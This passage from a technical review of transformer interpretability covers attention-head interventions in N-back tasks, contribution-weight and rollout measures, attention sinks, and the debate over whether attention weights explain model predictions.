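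Gong next changed the models' activity to see which changes would improve their answers. There were 43 combinations of model and N, after Gong left out two with a d' close to zero. The median effects were as follows:

| Intervention | Change in d' |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads (τ = 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads (τ = 2; N = 2 and 3 only) | −0.32 |
| Replace the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages | −0.93 |
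| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Remove half of the letter identity from every non-target item | +0.60 |
| Remove all of it | +0.46 |
| Remove half of a random subspace of the same size from those items | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity instead | −1.54 |

Ablating the top heads lowered d' in 42 of the 43 cases, so these heads matter, but sharpening them made little difference. When Gong changed the temperature of every head in a model at once, some flattening worked best in 19 of 30 cases and sharpening worked best in only two.

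To remove letter identity, Gong first calculated the average residual-stream vector for each of the 20 letters. The differences between these averages span a subspace with 19 dimensions. At every layer, the intervention then changes the vector h at each token of a non-target item:

h_new = h − α P(h − μ)

Here μ is the average over all letters, P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the letter subspace, and α is the fraction to remove. With α = 0.5, d' rose in 42 of the 43 cases. The median false-alarm rate at N = 2 and 3 fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate hardly changed (0.81 before and 0.83 after).

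A simple model of the decision explains why this could help. Let S be the difference between match and non-match trials that comes from the target, and β the difference that comes from the other items. β is negative if lures push non-match trials towards "match". The other items also add variance σ_D², and the remaining noise has variance σ_z². Then

d'(α) = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

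If S = 2, β = −0.5 and both variances are 1, d' is 1.06 with no removal, 1.57 with half removed and 2 with everything removed. Removing the other letters raises d' by reducing both the bias from lures and the variance. The formula predicts that complete removal works best, but half removal did better in the experiment, and Gong's model does not explain why.

Xiong and colleagues used a weaker intervention that removes a single direction at the answer positions. When Gong replicated it, d' rose by a median of 0.11. It helped the weakest models most, whereas Gong's own intervention helped larger models more.

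### Do the interventions separate the two accounts?

The small effect of sharpening is weaker evidence against the precision account than it seems. Sharpening adds weight to whichever item already has the most, which on a lure trial may be the lure. So it could strengthen the response to both matches and lures and leave d' almost unchanged.

Gong also gives a mathematical reason why sharpening can do so little. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the target's line, the other items can influence the decision through that head by at most ε times a constant. This limit is tight when ε is small, but on most lure errors a neighbouring line gets more attention than the target. On those trials, which cause most of the false alarms, ε is more than one half and the limit is loose.

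Removing letter identity does not isolate interference either, because a head computes its keys from the same vectors that the intervention changes. If a lure loses half of its letter identity, it should resemble the query letter less, and a head that attends to that letter should give it less weight. The improvement could therefore come partly from better attention. The formula above omits this effect because it treats the route from each item to the decision as fixed. Repeating the intervention with the original attention weights would show how much of the improvement remains when only the content changes.

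The intervention also makes the task easier whichever explanation of the failures is correct, because it makes a lure more like an ordinary non-match. A model that followed the looser rule of looking for any recent repeat would also improve. The procedure spares only the target, which means the researcher has to specify the target's position, so Gong presents it as a causal test and not as a way to improve models.

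The random-subspace control shows that the choice of directions matters, but it is easy to pass because, in a model whose vectors have 512 entries, 19 random directions contain on average less than 4% of an item's letter content. Removing the target's letter is a closer comparison because it uses the same subspace on a different item. This removal lowered d' sharply, so the models use the target's letter in their decisions.

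### Larger models

The medians hide three models in which attention often missed the target even on matches:

| Model | Missed matches with attention elsewhere, N = 2 | N = 3 | Change in d' without the top ten heads, N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 16% | 7% | −1.36 | −0.93 |
| GPT-2 Large | 72% | 54% | −1.16 | −0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 45% | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68% | 51% | −0.48 | −0.17 |

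Qwen2.5-14B is the largest and most accurate model in the study, yet on most of the matches it missed, its main heads attended somewhere other than the target. Its attention data don't favour the interference account, although Gong writes that the results do so in every model. The claim that attention finds the target on missed matches holds well in 12 of the 15 models.

One explanation is that the five selected heads no longer represent what Qwen2.5-14B does. Ablating its top ten heads lowered d' by only 0.48 at N = 2 and 0.17 at N = 3, so much of the computation must happen in other heads, which may attend to the target. This doesn't explain GPT-2 Large, where ablation reduced performance considerably. Its top heads matter even though they attend to none of the three lines that Gong measured. Earlier layers might have copied the letters to other tokens, where these heads read them.

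The letter-removal test gives stronger evidence of interference in larger models. Removing half of the letter identity from the other items raised the d' of Qwen2.5-14B from 2.42 to 2.88 at N = 2, from 1.60 to 3.38 at N = 3 and from 1.29 to 2.05 at N = 4. The model did better at 3-back with the removal than at 2-back without it. However, the same doubts about what the intervention changes apply here.

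Gong analysed only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and notes that the findings about individual heads may not carry over to larger ones. Llama 3.1 70B, which retrieved 99% of the letters correctly at 2-back, is five times that size. Researchers haven't established whether models that succeed at N-back select the target by its position, or still search for the matching letter and then make better use of its distance.

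Larger models are still prone to interference in other tasks. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters on proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts the recall of later information. Retrieval accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of interference and did not level off. These results are behavioural, so they don't show whether the models attended to the wrong item or found the right one and misread it.

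## What can attention weights not show?

An attention map records how much weight a head put on each position, but it does not by itself show which item contributed most, what information the head collected, or why the model gave its answer. In the N-back experiments, for example, language models often attended to the target and still missed the match. Llama 3.1 70B found almost every letter, although none of its heads put much weight on the right position.

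### Weight and contribution

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so an item's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07, while a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 1 adds one of length 0.3, which is more than four times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each item adds, which is known as norm-weighted attention:

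‖a_ij f(x_j)‖ = a_ij ‖f(x_j)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is the vector at position j when it enters the layer, W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and the output matrix W_O converts that vector for the residual stream. The researchers applied this measure to BERT, an early language model from Google, on 992 Wikipedia passages. A marker that separates paragraphs received very large weights, but an earlier study had found that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The changes had little effect because the marker's vectors were short, and they tended to be shortest where the weight was highest (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens). BERT also reduced the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, without giving them less weight.

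Length leaves out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, although both have large norms. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply the weight by the relative length and by the cosine of the angle between the item's vector and the head's output o_i:

c_ij = a_ij · (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, f(x_j))

These contributions sum to 1 like attention weights, but they can be negative. The following example uses single numbers instead of vectors, so the head's output is −0.12 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.28:

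| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | −0.2 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Target | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Another letter | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The first token has twice the target's weight but works against the output.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures by using each one to rank the tokens in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Predictions worsened most when the tokens were ranked by contribution weight, and raw attention gave the poorest ranking. Adding direction improved the ranking more than adding length did. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first, and weight and direction together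 accounted for 83%.

These measures don't show how much an item affects the answer, because later layers may use only part of what a head adds to the residual stream. If most of a head's output encodes letter identity and only a small component signals a match, the item with the highest contribution weight may have no effect on the match signal. In the one-layer N-back models, an item's weight multiplied by its u_j is its exact contribution to the decision, but deeper models have no single readout of this kind.

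*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports an extreme case of the gap between attention weight and effect on the output. The model reads a list of numbers from number theory. Patching the entry with index 31 changed the output most, although this entry received less than 1% of the attention in the head listed for comparison. Entry 11 was one of the two that received the most attention, but its effect was not among the ten largest.

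### Positions and items

The attention weight on a position doesn't necessarily measure attention to the item at that position, because earlier layers may have moved information elsewhere, for instance from a letter to the answer after it or from an object to background patches.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed attention rollout to trace weights back to the original tokens. For each layer ℓ, they average the heads' attention matrices and mix the result with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream. They then multiply the matrices of all L layers:

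Â_ℓ = 0.5 A_ℓ + 0.5 I and R = Â_L ⋯ Â_2 Â_1

Each entry of R is the sum of the strengths of all routes from a token to a later position, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose that in the second of two layers, the query letter d puts 0.60 of its attention on the answer after h, 0.10 on h and 0.30 on itself. In the first layer, the answer put 0.80 on h and 0.20 on itself, while h and d attended only to themselves. After the identity matrix is mixed in, d's shares in the second layer are 0.30 for the answer, 0.05 for h and 0.65 for itself. The answer's first-layer share for h becomes 0.40. Rollout then assigns h

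0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.17

which is more than its raw second-layer weight of 0.10, because most of the information about h arrived by way of the answer.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn to measure its importance. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout. Rollout had little advantage in a pretrained model that judged sentiment. There, the last layer's correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

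Rollout uses only attention weights, so it counts a token with a large weight as important even when its value vector is short. It also gives the residual stream a fixed weight of one half, although a layer's update can be much longer or shorter than the vector it is added to. If some heads attend more to matching items and others to non-matching ones, averaging over heads hides the difference. Under a causal mask, rollout favours early tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how information could spread through attention, not of exactly how the model's vectors change.

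*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that attention rollout does not depend on which answer has the highest score. In a same-different task, one map would therefore have to explain the evidence for both "same" and "different".

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from most positions, whatever its content. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) identifies sinks by averaging the attention each token receives and selecting the tokens that score far above the average. In ordinary language models, the sink is usually the first token.

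*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises the original explanation, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2023. A head that finds no strong match still has to put its weight somewhere, and early tokens are available from every later position. This does little harm if the sink has a short value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the inequality

‖Σ_j a_ij v_j‖ ≤ Σ_j a_ij ‖v_j‖

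If a head puts 0.9 of its attention weight on a vector of length 0.05 and the rest on vectors of length 1, its output has length at most 0.145, so the head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

Sinks can still affect a model's output, however. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vectors pointed slightly away from those of other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), while the other tokens' vectors pointed slightly towards one another (about 0.2). As they shrank the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions that accumulate from many weakly attended tokens.

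How a sink forms depends on the model. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector becomes much longer around layer 2, the same layer where attention to it jumps. This doesn't prove that one causes the other. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) used interventions to trace the sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's treatment of position, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of these components.

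Excluding the first token may not remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found further sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers and sometimes last only a few layers. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks at language tags and punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200, and recommends restricting the analysis to content tokens. In an N-back prompt with one letter per line, the line breaks and answers could also act as sinks.

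A sink can inflate the weight on a target that shares its position. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention declines with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on the token 95 places back was 87% below that on the token five places back. At 100 places back, the average weight was 267% above the five-place value, because their sampling scheme reached the first token at exactly that distance. An N-back stream with no text before it would produce the same artefact at letter N + 1, whose target is the first letter.

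Removing the sink from the calculation can also hide a real effect. Suppose that a match multiplies the target's exponentiated score by 10 and changes nothing else:

| Trial | Sink | Target | Other items | Target's share without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Match | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The target's weight more than triples on a match, but its share of the weight outside the sink rises only from 0.80 to 0.98. Most of the extra weight comes from the sink. A later layer could use this shift away from the sink to answer "same", so the sink's weight needs to be reported separately for match and non-match trials.

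### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute over this question began with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running state. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that process text in both directions and combine the states with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

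Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation with the gradients was only 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. They suspected that the recurrent states lowered the correlation, since each can contain information from the whole text. A deep transformer has the same difficulty, because a position no longer represents only one item.

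Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling them at random often changed the output very little. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 on the classification tasks. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the prediction stayed the same. They argued that a heat map of either set would be misleading. There were exceptions, such as when a network judged from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

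Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that alternative weights don't show that the original ones are meaningless, because a model can have several valid explanations for one prediction. Jain and Wallace had also chosen new weights separately for each text, without finding a network that would produce them. An average film review has 179 words and there are only two possible answers, so it is unsurprising that some other combination of weights gives the same result.

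Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained networks with uniform attention weights and found that scores on two news datasets hardly changed, so those datasets could not be used to test whether attention explains a network's predictions. They also retrained the original network from different random starts to measure how much its attention weights varied. The weights varied widely on some texts in the diabetes task, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising.

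Next, they trained complete adversarial networks that imitated the original predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. Such networks exist, but their weights were less extreme than the ones found text by text. Finally, they imposed each set of weights on a simple network that processed words without context. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases found with the share of positive answers that are right:

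| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful even to a different network, and the adversarial weights were much less useful except in the anaemia task. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the existence of adversarial networks should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model reached its prediction. Plausibility is a weaker requirement, because a plausible explanation only has to make sense to a person.

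In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova questioned the purpose of the debate and argued that researchers who want to find the input words that matter most for a prediction should use saliency methods, which were designed for that. A list of important items is not enough to explain a same-different judgement, because the query item and the target matter on both match and non-match trials, and how the model compares them remains an open question.

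The one-layer N-back models can't do the task without attention, but even in these models a high attention weight doesn't explain the answer, because many of them attend to other items when the target matches.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a later move from inspecting weights to changing heads. Researchers have also recently studied why a head attends where it does. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers with "B". Saying that the model attended to "B" doesn't explain why it chose that option. They found that features for "correct answer" at the options drew the heads' attention, and that moving these features to another option changed the model's choice.

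### Strong attention with little effect

Attention weights can show that a head specialises in a relation, but not how much the model depends on that head. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested this dependence on four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. For example, "The flower by the bed is" can continue with "blooming", which fits the flower, or "made", which fits the bed. The researchers forced all four heads to attend only to "bed" at the verb and measured which continuation the model preferred. A score of 1 means that the model behaves as if the true subject were the only noun, and 0 means that it behaves as if the other noun were. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject on average.

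It was unclear whether these heads matter more than others. The researchers compared them with random sets of four heads, using resampled sentences. When they measured the effect on the pairs of continuations, the random heads had the larger effect in 12% of comparisons, above the 5% limit they had set. When they measured the change in all next-word probabilities, the random heads had the larger effect in 3.5% of comparisons. The study covers one small model and 48 sentences, but it shows that a textbook attention pattern can have a modest effect.

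Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, found the same dissociation on a larger scale. They examined 50 combinations of model, language pair and grammatical phenomenon. In each, the right translation of a word depends on earlier text, as when German requires a gender for the English "it". They set a head's total weight on one relation to a chosen value and kept the weights on all other tokens in the same proportions to one another. They checked how often the model gave the correct translation a higher probability than the wrong ones.

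Some heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model, already attended strongly to a relevant relation. Head 9 in layer 14, for example, attends from the place where the model predicts the pronoun to the corresponding place in the source sentence. The researchers varied its weight on that relation from 0.01 to 0.99, and accuracy did not change significantly at any value. If accuracy had failed to improve only because the weight was already high enough, lowering the weight should have reduced accuracy. They suggest that other heads do the same job, such as a head in the next layer that attends to the source pronoun itself.

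Other heads did affect accuracy. Raising the weight of head 15 in layer 21 on the source pronoun increased accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, from 83.1%. Some heads improved performance when forced to attend to any of several relations. A head's average attention was therefore a poor guide to whether it could improve accuracy.

In a broader intervention, Dangal and Shakya added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised the average weight on these tokens by 16–24%. This had no effect on retrieval in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and mixed or possibly harmful effects in two other models. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing without determining how well it retrieves information. The evidence for this is limited because the absolute increase was tiny (from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in one model). They also verified the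 increase only for tokens five places back, not at the longer distances where they found no effect.

### Limits of the causal tests

Interventions can put a model in a state that never occurs normally. Suppose a head's output is +1 on match trials and −1 on non-match trials. With 8 matches and 16 non-matches, mean ablation replaces both outputs with −0.33, a value that later layers have never received from this head. Forced attention has a similar problem. When Maka and colleagues set the weight on one relation to 0.99, only 0.01 remained for everything else. They therefore interpret a gain in accuracy as an effect of the added attention, but a loss may only mean that the head lost information from another important token. A pattern patch avoids such extreme values by copying weights from a run on a real input, although the combination of two runs can still be unusual.

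A small effect from changing a head is hard to interpret if other heads can compensate. Kamath and colleagues could stop Haiku from repeating a name by changing fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the others. This suggests that later heads normally compensate by attending to places they would otherwise ignore. The problem may grow with model size, since ablating the top heads did less damage in the larger models Gong tested.

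Using ablation and patching together gives a stronger test. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt. They selected sets of heads in Pythia-410M for which ablation removed the effect of the counts, and patching in the set's average outputs from another count reproduced that effect in both directions. They then tested eight of these heads on a new task, deciding which of two statements was supported by more reports. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of the same size from the same layers.

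Probes have a different limitation. A researcher can often use them to read information that the model doesn't use, such as the position of lures in the N-back models and the judgements about pairs in CLIP's later layers.

A powerful probe can even make the comparison itself. Suppose a position contains the current letter and a copy of the target, but the model has not compared them. A linear probe can't reliably read "same" or "different" from the two separate letters, for the same reason that an additive readout can't. A probe that multiplies features of the two letters could, and its success would be easy to mistake for evidence that the model had made the comparison. Showing that the model uses the information requires changing that information and observing the effect on the model's answer.

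### What each claim requires

The table applies these points to common claims about heads in same-different tasks:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Insufficient alone |
|---|---|---|
| The head finds the target | Its weight goes to the target on non-match and lure trials too, exceeds the uniform level, and follows the target when the task moves it. Changing the letter there changes what the head reads. | High average weight on the target, or high weight on match trials |
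| The head compares the items | Its weights or output depend on whether the items are equal, for many different pairs in the same positions. This dependence is absent from the vectors it reads, and patching it changes the answer. | Strong attention from one item to the other |
| The answer depends on this head | Patching its output between minimal pairs changes the answer, and ablation on new inputs does more harm than ablating random heads from the same layer. | A specialised attention pattern or a high contribution weight |
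| The answer does not depend on this head | Ablation has no effect even when the researcher also removes likely substitutes or freezes the other heads' attention. | No effect when the head alone is ablated |
| The model uses a fact that a probe reads | Changing that fact in the model's vectors, and little else, changes the answer as predicted. | High probe accuracy |
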